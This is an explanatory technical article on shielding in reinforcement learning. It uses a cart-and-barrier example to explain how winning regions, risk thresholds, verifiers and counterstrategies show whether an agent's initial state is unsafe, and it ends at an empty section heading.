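# Unsafe initial states in shielded reinforcement learning

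## What does a shield do, and when is a state unsafe?

Shielding is a method for keeping a reinforcement-learning agent safe, both while it learns and afterwards. A *shield* removes or replaces the agent's unsafe actions before they take effect. Engineers usually compute it in advance from a description of how the environment behaves and a precise statement of what must never happen. If the description is right, the shield comes with a mathematical guarantee that the forbidden outcome never occurs, whatever the agent tries. This guarantee holds only if the agent starts in a state from which it can still avoid that outcome forever. Any other starting state is an *unsafe initial state*, from which the shield guarantees nothing, even if no accident has happened yet.

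### The agent and the cart

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its *policy*, and it learns by adjusting the policy to increase the total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. The standard mathematical model of the environment is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (one of them the initial state), a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action.

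The running example is a cart rolling towards a barrier. Its state is a pair (d, v), where d is the distance to the barrier and v is the speed, both whole numbers. At each step the agent can brake, which lowers v by 1 but not below 0; hold, which leaves v unchanged; or accelerate, which raises v by 1. The cart then moves, and d falls by the *new* speed. Contact means that d is 0 or less. From (7, 4), braking leads to (4, 3), holding to (3, 4) and accelerating to (2, 5).

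If the reward favours speed, an untrained agent will learn about the barrier by hitting it. One remedy is to subtract reward for every collision, but the agent learns from the penalty only after a collision, and it may still collide again. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) tried this with a simulated car that learned to drive around a block, with a penalty and a restart after each crash into a wall. The unshielded car improved steadily but was still crashing when the simulation ended. With a shield that took two seconds to compute, the car never crashed and learned faster.

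### The safety specification and the model

The *safety specification* states what must never happen. In the technical sense, a requirement is a safety requirement if every violation shows up in finite time and nothing later in the run can repair it. For example, "the cart never touches the barrier" is a safety requirement, but "the cart eventually arrives" is not, because a cart that hasn't arrived yet may still do so.

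Safety specifications can also involve timing. In another example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a controller fills a 100-litre hot-water tank through a valve. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for three seconds to limit wear. Checking the valve rule requires remembering when the valve last moved. A *safety automaton* is a small machine that keeps track of such information by updating its own state as it reads the run step by step. It enters an error state once the run has broken the specification. The cart's automaton needs only two states, one for "no contact so far" and one for error, because contact is visible from d alone.

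The shield also needs a *model*, a description of how the environment responds to actions. The model can be much coarser than the full MDP, leaving out the reward and everything else that has no bearing on safety, but it must allow for everything the real environment can do. In the tank model, the inflow is anywhere between 1 and 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and the outflow is anywhere between 0 and 1. Some shields also drop the probabilities. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, keep every next state that has a probability above zero and discard the probabilities themselves, so a one-in-a-million outcome counts as much as a likely one. Other shields keep the probabilities and permit a small chance of violation. Because the shield is derived from the model, its guarantee depends on the model too. Wongpiromsarn,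 Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, point out that proofs in formal methods generally concern the model and not the actual system.

Combining the model with the automaton gives a larger model, in which each state pairs a state of the original model with a state of the automaton, which tracks the specification. A *violating state* is one in which the specification is already broken. For the cart, these are the states with d ≤ 0.

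Whether a shield can identify an unsafe state depends on what the state includes. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked and lethal at high speed. If the model records only the car's position, both cases are the same state. The paper's solution is to have the shield remember recent positions so it can calculate speed and acceleration. It proves that a limit on speed requires one remembered state, a limit on acceleration two, and so on. The cart doesn't have this problem because its state already includes its speed.

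### Before the agent or after it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In the first case, it gives the agent a list of the safe actions in the current state, and the agent picks one. Alshiekh and colleagues named this *preemptive* shielding, and later papers mostly call it *pre-shielding*. In *post-posed* shielding, or *post-shielding*, the shield checks the agent's choice and replaces any unsafe action with a safe one.

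The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield affects learning more than safety. A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that can accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield works with any agent, even one already trained without a shield, but it is less clear how an agent should learn from an action the shield replaced. Suppose the agent chose to accelerate and the shield braked. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. The agent can record a penalty for accelerating, or it can record the reward from braking as though accelerating had earned it. The second option does no harm as long as the shield stays in place, because the shield will always replace accelerating with braking in that state. With either option, the shield has to stay on after training, since the final policy may still choose unsafe actions.

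The shield's position doesn't affect where an agent may start. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn each kind of shield into the other, and in the classical construction both rely on the same sorting of actions into safe and unsafe. That sorting takes a lot of computation, so it is normally done ahead of time. The software library described in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) does it once before training and stores the results. While the agent runs, the shield only has to match the current observation to a state of the model and look up the stored result.

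### The safety game

An action can be unsafe long before anything goes wrong. A car heading for a cliff has to slow down well before the edge, as Alshiekh and colleagues remark, so a shield that acted only at the last moment would be too late. In their water tank example, the shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, although the tank holds 100. Once opened, the valve stays open for three seconds, which adds 6 litres at 2 litres per second with no outflow.

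To compute such limits automatically, designers treat the problem as a *safety game* between the agent and the environment. The agent chooses actions, and the environment chooses among the outcomes that the model allows. The environment is assumed to play to cause a violation. The agent wins if it never reaches a violating state, and a winning strategy ensures this whatever the environment does. The *winning region*, usually written W, is the set of states from which the agent has a winning strategy. A state outside W that is not yet violating is a *losing state*, from which the agent cannot guarantee that it will avoid a violation. Some papers call such states dangerous.

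The winning region comes out of a backward computation:

1. Mark all violating states.
2. Mark every further state in which each action of the agent leaves the environment some reply that leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round marks nothing new. The unmarked states are W.

With finitely many states, this process must stop, and its running time grows linearly with the size of the game. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a delivery drone in a gusty street. The drone is in a cell next to a building and can fly north or east. Flying east takes it into the building. Flying north would normally be safe, but in the model the wind can push the drone north-east, which also takes it into the building. Because either action can end in a collision, the first round marks the cell, even though the wind might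 well have stayed calm.

If a state is marked by round i, the environment can force a violation within i steps, as *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) notes for the same computation.

### Running the computation on the cart

Each of the cart's actions has exactly one outcome in a given state, so a state is losing when all three actions lead to marked states. The distance never grows, so limiting the starting distance and setting a top speed of, say, 5 keeps the model finite. At top speed, accelerating has the same effect as holding.

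Checking the braking action is enough. Braking never leaves the cart faster or closer to the barrier than holding or accelerating would, so any manoeuvre that would keep the cart safe after those actions would also keep it safe after braking. If braking leads to a marked state, holding and accelerating do too.

The computation begins with every state where d ≤ 0. In the first round, it marks the states from which braking leads to contact in one step. Braking at speed v moves the cart v − 1 units, so these are the states with d ≤ v − 1. At speed 4, that means distances 1, 2 and 3. It does not mark (5, 4) in this round, because braking there leads to (2, 3), where the cart has not yet made contact.

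But the first round also marked (2, 3), because braking from it moves the cart 2 units, to the barrier. The second round therefore marks (5, 4). Braking from there leads to (2, 3) and holding leads to (1, 4), both marked in round one, while accelerating leads to (0, 5), which is contact. The third round marks (6, 4), from which braking leads to (3, 3), and later rounds mark no more states at speed 4. The table gives the largest marked distance at each speed.

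| Speed | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

The last column is the cart's stopping distance. A cart that brakes from speed v until it stands still covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 units, which adds up to v(v − 1)/2. It stays clear of the barrier exactly when it had more room than that to begin with, so the winning region is the set of states with

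d > v(v − 1)/2.

At speed 4 the stopping distance is 6, so the state (7, 4) is winning, but braking is the only safe action there. Holding leads to (3, 4), where the cart needs more than 6 units to stop safely but has only 3. Accelerating leads to (2, 5), where it needs more than 10 but has only 2. Braking is also the only safe action at the next three states, (4, 3), (2, 2) and (1, 1), after which the cart stands still one unit from the barrier. The shield therefore determines the agent's action at all four steps. With more room, it hardly restricts the agent. At (20, 2), for example, all three actions are safe.

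The state (5, 4) is losing. The cart is five units from the barrier and nothing has been damaged, but even full braking takes it to (2, 3) and then to (0, 2). A camera would show a similar scene in both cases, which differ only by two units of distance.

### The induction and its first step

The shield's guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the agent is in W at some step. By the definition of W, at least one action keeps it in W whatever the environment does. The shield allows only such actions, so the agent is still in W at the next step. An agent that starts in W therefore stays there, and since W contains no violating states, it never breaks the specification. Brorholt and colleagues give nearly the same argument, beginning with the condition that the system starts in a controllable state, their term for a state in W.

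Bloem, Könighofer and Seidl (2013), in *SAT-Based Synthesis Methods for Safety Specs*, separate out what the proof uses. They list three conditions under which a set of states W yields a safe controller:

- every initial state lies in W;
- W contains only states in which the specification is unbroken;
- from every state in W, the controller can force the next state to lie in W as well.

For the cart, if d > v(v − 1)/2, then d is above 0, so there is no contact and the middle condition holds. For the last condition, suppose a moving cart brakes. Its new distance is d − (v − 1), which is greater than v(v − 1)/2 − (v − 1). That equals (v − 1)(v − 2)/2, the stopping distance at the new speed. A cart that is already standing still can brake and stay where it is. Both conditions therefore hold wherever a run begins. Only the condition on initial states depends on the starting point, and (7, 4)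 meets it while (5, 4) does not. A shield for a cart that starts at (5, 4) may be computed without error, but the induction behind it has no base case.

The literature does not always state this condition explicitly. The correctness proof of Alshiekh and colleagues relies on all of the shield's reachable states being winning, which follows if the initial state is winning. The three assumptions they list for their framework are that the environment is an MDP, that an abstraction of it is available, and that the learner can observe the shield's state, and none of these concerns the initial state. Heck and colleagues, describing the same classical shields nine years later, do include the condition, saying that the shields keep the system out of bad states whenever it starts in a safe one.

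Within the model, no shield can guarantee safety for the cart at (5, 4). The backward computation marks a state only when every action leaves the environment a way to force a violation, so no strategy is certain to succeed from a marked state. The same holds in games with richer specifications, which may also require that something good keeps happening. No strategy can ensure such a specification from outside the winning region, a known result that *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses in its proofs. An agent in a losing state may still avoid a violation by luck. If the wind stays calm, the drone gets away and may even return to W. The cart's model has no wind, and the cart will hit the barrier in every run the model allows.

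A specification is *realizable* if some controller can meet it against every behaviour of the modelled environment. Bloem and colleagues show that a safety specification is realizable exactly when a set W satisfying all three conditions exists. "The cart never touches the barrier" is thus realizable for a cart that starts at (7, 4) but not for one that starts at (5, 4), although the wording and the physics are identical. A *verifier* is a procedure that checks, usually before deployment, whether a system meets its specification from given initial states. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe verification as checking one given control strategy, which yields either a yes or an example of a run that goes wrong, whereas *synthesis*, the family to which shield computation belongs, determines whether any strategy would work. A cart that always holds its speed fails verification from both (7, 4)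 and (5, 4), but a better policy would pass only from (7, 4).

At (5, 4), a pre-shield that follows the rule exactly gives the agent an empty list of actions, and a post-shield has no safe action to substitute. The cart still moves, so a working shield needs a *fallback action* for such states, but the guarantee doesn't cover any fallback action.

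## How does a shield or verifier find that the initial state is unsafe?

An engineer can usually tell before the agent's first move whether a shield can protect it. The basic test is to check whether the initial state is in the winning region. This test changes when the specification permits some risk, the state space is continuous, or the agent cannot observe which state it is in.

### Looking the state up

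If the model has finitely many states and the specification permits no violations, the initial state is safe exactly when it belongs to W. The cart is therefore safe starting at (7, 4) but not at (5, 4). If the agent may start in any of several states, all of them must be in W.

For the initial state to be safe, W must contain that state, not just any state. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, describe the test as checking that the winning region is not empty, and note that no shield exists if it is. Their definition gives the winning region its own initial states, so an empty region means that no strategy works from the start. If W is a plain set of states, as it is for the cart, checking only that W is not empty would accept (5, 4), because W contains (7, 4) and many other states.

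In their running example, a small change to one rule makes the specification unrealizable. At each step the environment picks an integer x and the system answers with an integer y. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9. If x is 10 or more, the current y must not exceed x. A system that always answers 10 obeys both rules, so the specification is realizable. If the second rule instead required y to be strictly less than x, the environment could play 5 and then 10, and the system would need an integer above 9 and below 10. No such integer exists, so the specification would be unrealizable. With real numbers it would still be realizable, because the system could always answer 9.5.

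### The unchecked step in the 2017 construction

Alshiekh and colleagues start their shield in the safety game's initial state g₀, but their construction never checks that g₀ is in the winning region W. In their water tank example, most of the game's 602 states are winning, so the missing check would rarely be noticed.

The definitions determine what happens when g₀ is losing. In this version of the game the environment moves first by supplying an observation l. The agent then chooses an action a, and the game moves to the state δ(g, l, a). A preemptive shield gives the agent the list

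{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.

A state in which the specification is unbroken belongs to W exactly when this list contains at least one action for every observation. If g₀ is losing, at least one observation therefore produces an empty list. Other observations may still produce a non-empty list, and a run that begins with one of them enters W on its first step and stays there, so a few test runs from a losing state may look normal. For the cart at (5, 4), however, the list is empty for every observation.

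When the list is empty, a post-posed shield has no safe replacement either, and the definition assigns no output. A program based on that definition might crash or let the original action through, depending on its implementation.

The correctness proof must show that every run satisfies the specification and that the shield always offers at least one action. It derives both from the claim that all the shield's reachable states are winning by construction. But the construction only keeps the shield in W once it is there, and g₀ is itself a reachable state. If g₀ is losing, the claim is false, and the shield can run out of actions. The statement about runs may still be true. If the shield permits no action at (5, 4), it permits no runs, so "every permitted run is safe" is vacuously true.

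### Comparing minimal risk with a threshold

Requiring the initial state to be in W is too strict when some risk is acceptable. Suppose the cart's brakes fail on 1% of attempts, leaving its speed unchanged. They could fail every time, so every moving cart is in a losing state, however far away the barrier is. The *minimal risk*, the lowest probability of violation that any policy can achieve from a state, is more useful. The initial state is acceptable if its minimal risk is no greater than the *threshold*, the highest probability of violation that the specification permits.

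From (7, 4), the cart has to brake successfully four times in a row, and a single failure makes a collision certain. The minimal risk is therefore 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, so this initial state is safe under a 5% threshold but not under a 1% threshold. At (5, 4), the minimal risk is 100%, because even working brakes cannot prevent a collision.

In larger models, a solver often computes only an upper bound on the minimal risk. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a function β that assigns every state a number between 0 and 1. β must equal 1 in violating states, and in any other state it must be at least as large as its expected value after the best available action. The paper's models give only a range for each transition probability, so it uses the highest expected value that the ranges allow. Any function that meets these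 conditions is an upper bound on the minimal risk.

For the cart with unreliable brakes, the calculation of β starts from the last braking step, at (1, 1), where β is 0.01. One step earlier, at (2, 2), the cart collides at once with probability 0.01 and otherwise reaches (1, 1), so β is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199. The same calculation gives about 0.0297 at (4, 3) and 0.0394 at (7, 4).

The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues starts with a violation budget equal to the threshold p. At each step, the agent assigns a budget to every possible next state. The expected value of these budgets cannot exceed the current budget, and each state must receive at least its β. The scheme can therefore start only if β is at most p in the initial state, and the shield's correctness theorem assumes this.

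A failed comparison is weaker evidence than a passed one, because the function that equals 1 everywhere also meets the conditions on β and makes every initial state fail for any threshold below 100%. To prove that an initial state is too risky, the solver needs a *lower* bound on the minimal risk that exceeds the threshold. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues saw this difference in one of their Pacman environments. With few samples of the environment's behaviour, the ranges of possible probabilities were too wide for any shield to meet the threshold. With more samples, they could build a shield that met it for the same initial state.

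For each action, the shielding library of Pranger and Könighofer computes the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. It labels a state dangerous if this probability exceeds the threshold for every action, in which case the shield allows the least risky actions. The agent therefore always has at least one allowed action, and a user who doesn't check the initial state's risk may not notice that the state is dangerous.

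The sample query in their paper also covers only 15 steps, and a horizon can be too short to reveal that a state is unsafe. Even with perfect brakes, the cart at (5, 4) can avoid contact on the first step but not on the second, so its minimal risk would be zero with a one-step horizon.

### Continuous states

If distance and speed can be any real numbers, a computer cannot mark states one by one. Engineers can instead look for a *controlled invariant set*, a set of states in which every state has at least one action that keeps the system inside the set. If this set contains the initial state and no violating state, the induction behind the shield's guarantee holds.

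For a real-valued cart, one such set consists of all states with d > v²/2. Suppose the cart is in this set and brakes from a speed v of at least 1. It moves v − 1 units, which leaves it more than

v²/2 − (v − 1) = ((v − 1)² + 1)/2

from the barrier. The new speed requires only (v − 1)²/2, so the cart is still in the set. At speeds below 1, braking stops it on the spot.

The state (9, 4) passes this test because 9 is greater than 8. The state (7, 4) fails it, although four braking steps would stop the cart safely. The set d > v²/2 is simple to describe but covers only part of the winning region, so a state outside it may be losing, like (5, 4), or safe, like (7, 4).

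Before deployment, a *realizability check* tests whether a shield can find a permitted action for every observation and every content of its memory, without singling out an initial state. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) calls a shield that can do this *proper*. A solver treats the observation and the memory as moves of the environment and determines whether the agent always has an action that obeys the rules. If it does, the shield has an action available wherever the robot starts.

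If the check fails, some combination of observation and memory leaves the agent without a permitted action, but the agent might never encounter that combination. For example, a cart's rule might be that its next state must lie in W. The check would reject this rule because no action satisfies it at (2, 3), yet a shielded cart that starts at (7, 4) never reaches (2, 3). Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their check can be overcautious in this way.

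The solver may also never return an answer, because no algorithm is guaranteed to finish the check for rules that refer back to earlier real-valued quantities. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by using only rules for which the current state and action fully determine the relevant next values.

### A clean test record and a failed check

Kim and colleagues used a simulated robot that navigates without a map to compare their check with ordinary testing. The robot measures distances to nearby obstacles with lidar, a laser sensor. Each episode begins with a new starting point, target and arrangement of obstacles. One group of rules forbids any turn or movement that could cause a collision in the next step. Another forbids repeating a recent action in the same position, so that the robot doesn't go back and forth forever.

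These rules can conflict. A robot surrounded by obstacles could normally stand still, but the rule against repetition soon forbids that too. Two actions count as the same if they fall in the same cell of a grid that divides up the possible actions. A longer memory or a coarser grid rules out more actions.

For nine combinations of memory length and grid size, the researchers skipped the formal check, ran 500 episodes, and counted those in which the shield found no permitted action:

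| Actions remembered | Grid size 3 | Grid size 5 | Grid size 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

With a memory of 100 and a grid size of 30, the shield never ran out of actions. The formal check still rejected this configuration because the rules leave no action in some situations.

According to the paper's text, the later experiments used a memory of 30 and a grid size of 13. That is not one of the nine combinations, but a memory of 13 and a grid size of 30 is, so the text probably has the two numbers switched. The row and column labels look right, since failures increase with longer memories and coarser grids, as expected from the rules.

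A run of 500 episodes without a failure doesn't rule out a failure rate of 0.6%, because a shield that failed that often would still have a 5% chance of getting through all 500. But the rejected situations may be ones that the robot can never reach. The experiment shows that testing can miss a conflict in the rules, but not whether any actual starting point was unsafe.

Passing the check didn't prevent every collision either. The check had established that there is always an action that satisfies the rules, given the sensor readings. When the researchers withheld lidar readings from one trained policy, it collided in 78% of runs. With only the collision rules in the shield, it had no collisions. With both groups of rules, it still collided in about 1% of runs. The researchers attribute these collisions to the robot's limited view of its surroundings and say more lidar sensors would prevent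 them.

### When the agent cannot observe its state

An agent with limited sensors may not know which state it starts in. It has a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) calls a belief winning if some policy is certain to avoid all bad states and reaches a goal with probability one. The test is whether the initial belief is winning. This depends only on which states are possible, not on their exact probabilities.

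But it isn't enough for each possible state to be winning on its own. For example, a drone in fog that cannot hover might know only that a building stands immediately to its east or west. If the building is to the east, flying west is safe, and vice versa. Both states are winning, but the drone has to choose one direction for both, so its belief is losing. The belief would be winning if the drone could safely find out where the building was before moving. One of Carr and colleagues' test environments offers such an option. An agent trying to escape a faster robot can scan the whole grid instead of moving, and in one illustrated run it does so after the shield has blocked two directions.

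The cart has no such conflict, because braking is the safest action in every state. If the cart might be at (7, 4) or (9, 4), it can brake without knowing which state it is in. If it might be at (7, 4) or (5, 4), the belief is losing, because no policy is safe from (5, 4).

A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of possible states, and working with these sets can take exponential time in the worst case. Carr and colleagues still computed every shield for their six grid environments within a few minutes.

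Their definition of a shield restricts the agent's actions only at winning beliefs. If the initial belief is losing, a shield that permits everything would satisfy this definition. Their theorem that every permitted policy is winning therefore relies on a winning initial belief, just as the proof of Alshiekh and colleagues relies on a winning initial state. The experiments gave no sign of a losing initial belief. Over 5,000 training episodes, a standard learning algorithm averaged 3,153 violations per environment without a shield and had none with one.

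This test also requires the agent to reach a goal, so it can fail even when the agent is in no danger. For example, an agent locked in an empty room may be safe, but its belief isn't winning if the goal is outside.

### What "unsafe" can mean

These tests can reject an initial state for quite different reasons:

| Finding | Meaning | Cart example |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | The specification is already broken | (0, 2) |
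| Losing | No policy can rule out a violation | (5, 4) with perfect brakes |
| Risk above threshold | Even the safest policy is too likely to cause a violation | (7, 4) with 1% brake failures and a 1% threshold |
| Uncertified | The test found no proof of safety, but a safe policy may exist | (7, 4) when the test is d > v²/2 |

A state can be losing even when the risk is small. If the brakes fail 1% of the time, (2, 1) is a losing state for the cart because two failures in a row would take it to the barrier, but the probability of that is only one in 10,000. A shield that ignores probabilities would reject this initial state, while one with a threshold of 1% would accept it. The two kinds of shield agree if the threshold is zero and the model is finite.

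A losing state can also look harmless because the danger depends on what has already happened. For example, the water tank may hold 98 litres with a valve that opened one second ago. Closing the valve now would break the three-second rule, but leaving it open for two more seconds could add another 4 litres and overflow the tank. The tank won't overflow if the outflow matches the inflow, but the controller can't ensure that.

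More computation or data can overturn a verdict that a state is uncertified. For example, an engineer might find a larger controlled invariant set than d > v²/2, or a solver might tighten its bound on the risk. If a state is losing in the model, further computation won't change that verdict, though it may be too cautious about the real world if the model includes gusts of wind that never occur on that street. A solver can confirm that a state is losing in the model by producing a strategy with which the environment defeats every policy. The same strategy can help explain what went wrong.

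### Some policy, this policy or every policy

Computing W shows whether at least one policy is safe from the initial state. If a verifier only rejects one particular policy, such as a trained neural network or the rule of always holding the cart's speed, another policy might still be safe from the same state.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks. On one task, Particle World, the five best agents had no collisions in 100 random trials. They then used a verifier to search a given range of inputs for any that made an agent's network break a safety rule, and it found such an input for all five. In a separate comparison, the same five agents had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62% without a shield. If those are rates per run, each agent had a better than even chance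 of completing 100 runs without a collision.

The verifier had found faults in the networks, possibly at inputs that no run would produce. These faults did not put the starting states outside the winning region. When the researchers added a shield, the collisions disappeared, so a safe action was available whenever one of the networks chose badly.

With the shield, however, the program took 31 to 40 times as long to run, even though the shield replaced only about 5% to 11% of the actions. Corsi and colleagues therefore proposed switching it on only where the network needs it. Their method divides the input space into regions and uses sampling to estimate where the network behaves safely. A formal verifier checks those estimates, and the method adds any region that fails to the unsafe ones. In Particle World this left around 60,000 unsafe regions, which the method groups into larger clusters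 so that the program can quickly check whether the current input lies in one. The shield is active only inside these clusters.

"Unsafe" here describes the behaviour of one network. An initial state in an unsafe region may be well inside W, in which case the shield can correct the network's mistakes. An initial state in a verified region is not always safe either, because the rule being verified may be only that the next step must not cause a collision. A policy that brakes at (5, 4) obeys this rule, since it takes the cart to (2, 3), but a collision on the following move is then unavoidable. To detect losing states, a verifier needs a rule that covers the whole future or one that requires the next state to lie in W.

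The strictest test is whether *every* policy is safe, in which case the agent needs no shield. No state of the cart passes this test, because an agent that keeps accelerating will hit the barrier from any distance. In the query language that Pranger and Könighofer use, a query beginning with "Pmin" returns the probability of a violation under the safest policy, and one beginning with "Pmax" returns it under the most dangerous policy. For (7, 4) with perfect brakes, a 15-step query gives 0 with "Pmin" and 1 with "Pmax". An engineer who used the "Pmax" result to judge the initial state would reject it, even though a shield can keep the cart safe from there by making it brake.

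## How can one find out why the initial state is unsafe?

A state can be losing for different reasons. The cart at (5, 4) cannot stop in the space it has. The water tank with 98 litres and a valve that opened one second ago is losing only because one rule keeps the valve open while another forbids an overflow. More room would help the cart and a looser valve rule would help the tank, so an engineer should find the reason before choosing a remedy.

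### The environment's winning plan

A *counterstrategy* is the environment's strategy for forcing a violation from a losing state. The backward computation of the winning region also produces a counterstrategy, which consists of the environment's replies that caused the computation to mark each state as losing. For the drone next to the building, the counterstrategy is to blow it north-east if it flies north. For the tank, it is two seconds of full inflow and no outflow.

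In *Debugging Formal Specifications Using Simple Counterstrategies*, Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem (2009) have an engineer play against the counterstrategy. If she has learned that her specification is unrealizable, she must have had some working controller in mind, but she can't run or simulate it because it doesn't exist. In their tool, she chooses the controller's moves herself, step by step, and the program responds with the counterstrategy's moves. She always loses, but after a few games she can work out which rules prevented her from winning.

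Large specifications can have counterstrategies that are too large for anyone to follow. One of the paper's test specifications describes an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of six devices may use a shared connection. The graph of all possible plays against the counterstrategy had 715 nodes. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes the same difficulty and notes that a few sequences of environment moves may be enough to expose the problem.

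The simplest explanation is a single sequence of environment moves that defeats every reply, which Könighofer and colleagues call a *countertrace*. A countertrace doesn't always exist. Suppose a system must announce at each step whether the next input will be 0 or 1. Any fixed sequence of inputs has a matching series of announcements, so no single sequence proves the task impossible. The environment wins only by waiting for the announcement and then choosing the other value. The researchers' search found a countertrace for 13 of 17 specifications with deliberately inserted errors.

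### Unrolling the specification

Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, search for short explanations directly, without computing a whole counterstrategy first. In their example, the environment picks an integer x at each step and the system answers with an integer y, under two rules:

- if x is below 2, the *next* y must be above 1;
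- if x is 2 or more, the current y must be below x.

The method considers runs of k steps, starting with k = 1 and raising k until it finds an explanation or reaches a limit. For each k it *unrolls* the specification, writing a separate copy of the rules for every step. It treats any requirement on a step beyond the end of the run as met. A solver then looks for values of x for which every choice of y breaks at least one rule.

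With k = 1, the first rule concerns a y beyond the end of the run, so only the second rule matters. The system can answer any x with a smaller number, and the solver finds nothing. With k = 2, the solver works on the formula

∃x₀, x₁ ∀y₀, y₁ ¬(φ₀ ∧ φ₁),

where φ₀ and φ₁ are the rules as they apply at steps 0 and 1. In words, there are two environment moves such that every pair of replies breaks a rule. The solver returns x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 2. Since x₀ is below 2, y₁ must be above 1, and since x₁ is 2, y₁ must also be below 2. No integer meets both conditions.

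Other values, such as x₀ = −50, would also work. If x represents a physical quantity such as wind speed, an engineer may learn more from a sequence without sudden jumps. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest using such preferences to choose among the solutions.

### When the environment has to react

An *unconditional explanation* is a sequence of environment moves that works however the system replies. In a *conditional explanation*, the environment's later moves depend on the system's earlier ones, so the quantifiers in the formula alternate between the two players: ∃x₀ ∀y₀ ∃x₁ ∀y₁, and so on.

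The paper's second example has four rules, again for integers:

- if x is below 5, the y three steps later must be above 9;
- if x is from 5 to 9, a negative y requires the next y to be above 9, and any other y requires the next y to be at most 9;
- if x is from 10 to 15, y must be below x;
- if x is above 15, y must be above x.

The environment can open with 7 and wait for the answer. If y is negative, the next y must be above 9, so the environment plays 10, which requires a y below 10. If y is 0 or more, the next y can be at most 9, so the environment plays 18, which requires a y above 18. Either way, the system breaks a rule on the second step. (One formula in the paper divides the two cases at 5 instead of 0, which must be a slip, because a system that answers 3 and then 9 would survive.)

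There is also an unconditional explanation, in which the environment plays any number below 5, then plays 10 three steps later. It takes four steps instead of two, but the engineer only has to read one sequence. Rodríguez and colleagues do not settle which kind is better, but they point out that the two may expose different faults.

Both searches are *sound*, meaning that any explanation they find proves the specification unrealizable. A failed unconditional search proves little, since the environment may be able to win only by reacting. If k is large enough, the conditional search will find an explanation for any unrealizable safety specification in the class the paper covers. If it finds nothing up to k = 20, the environment cannot force a violation within 20 steps but might be able to in 21. The pseudocode for one version of this search nevertheless returns "unreal" when it finds nothing,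 a conclusion the paper's theorems don't support. The class also limits how numerical values can carry over from one step to the next, so a cart whose real-valued distance depends on its previous distance may fall outside it.

The solver can work on the numerical formula directly, but it may never finish. One can instead sort the environment's infinitely many moves into a few cases first. In the example with two rules, these are x < 2, x = 2 and x > 2, and the search can ignore x > 2 because x = 2 leaves the system fewer answers. The remaining problem has only true-or-false variables, so the solver will finish, given enough time. Its solution, "below 2, then exactly 2", translates back into numbers such as 1 and 2.

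Rodríguez and colleagues timed both methods on eight industrial specifications, each in an original and a modified version. The table gives the range of times in seconds.

| Search | Steps | Sorted into cases | Directly on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 10 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.26–0.44 |
| Unconditional | 50 | 0.36–0.61 | 0.52–0.88 |
| Unconditional | 100 | 8–14 | 11–19 |
| Conditional | 10 | 341–5,343 | 493–7,837 (11 of 16 finished) |
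| Conditional | 20 | 475–6,563 (8 of 16 finished) | 681–7,029 (3 of 16 finished) |

Sorting the moves takes another 3 to 7 seconds. With sorting included, the two methods are about equally fast for unconditional searches of 100 steps. Conditional searches are far slower. Those that finished took between about six minutes and more than two hours for only 10 steps. Specifications with real-time deadlines can easily need more than 10 steps. For example, a 20-second deadline takes 100 steps of 0.2 seconds each.

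The paper's one shielding case is a drone that flies to a goal past circular danger zones in turbulent wind. The developers' shield specification is unrealizable. In an unconditional explanation, the wind pushes the drone into an obstacle however it flies, so the assumed turbulence is too strong. In a conditional explanation, the wind blows the drone off course, the drone recovers, and a stronger gust from the opposite direction then causes a collision. Here the fault is instead that the specification lets the wind reverse from one step to the next. The paper gives no times for this case.

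The simulator's settings make the first explanation plausible. The drone can move itself by at most 0.5 units per step along each axis, while the wind can move it by up to 0.6. If the shield's specification has the same limits, the drone cannot hold its position against the strongest steady wind, and it cannot avoid an obstacle that is close enough downwind. The simulator draws the wind at random at every step, so a long series of maximum gusts is rare, but a shield that ignores probabilities has to allow for it.

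### Requirements that conflict

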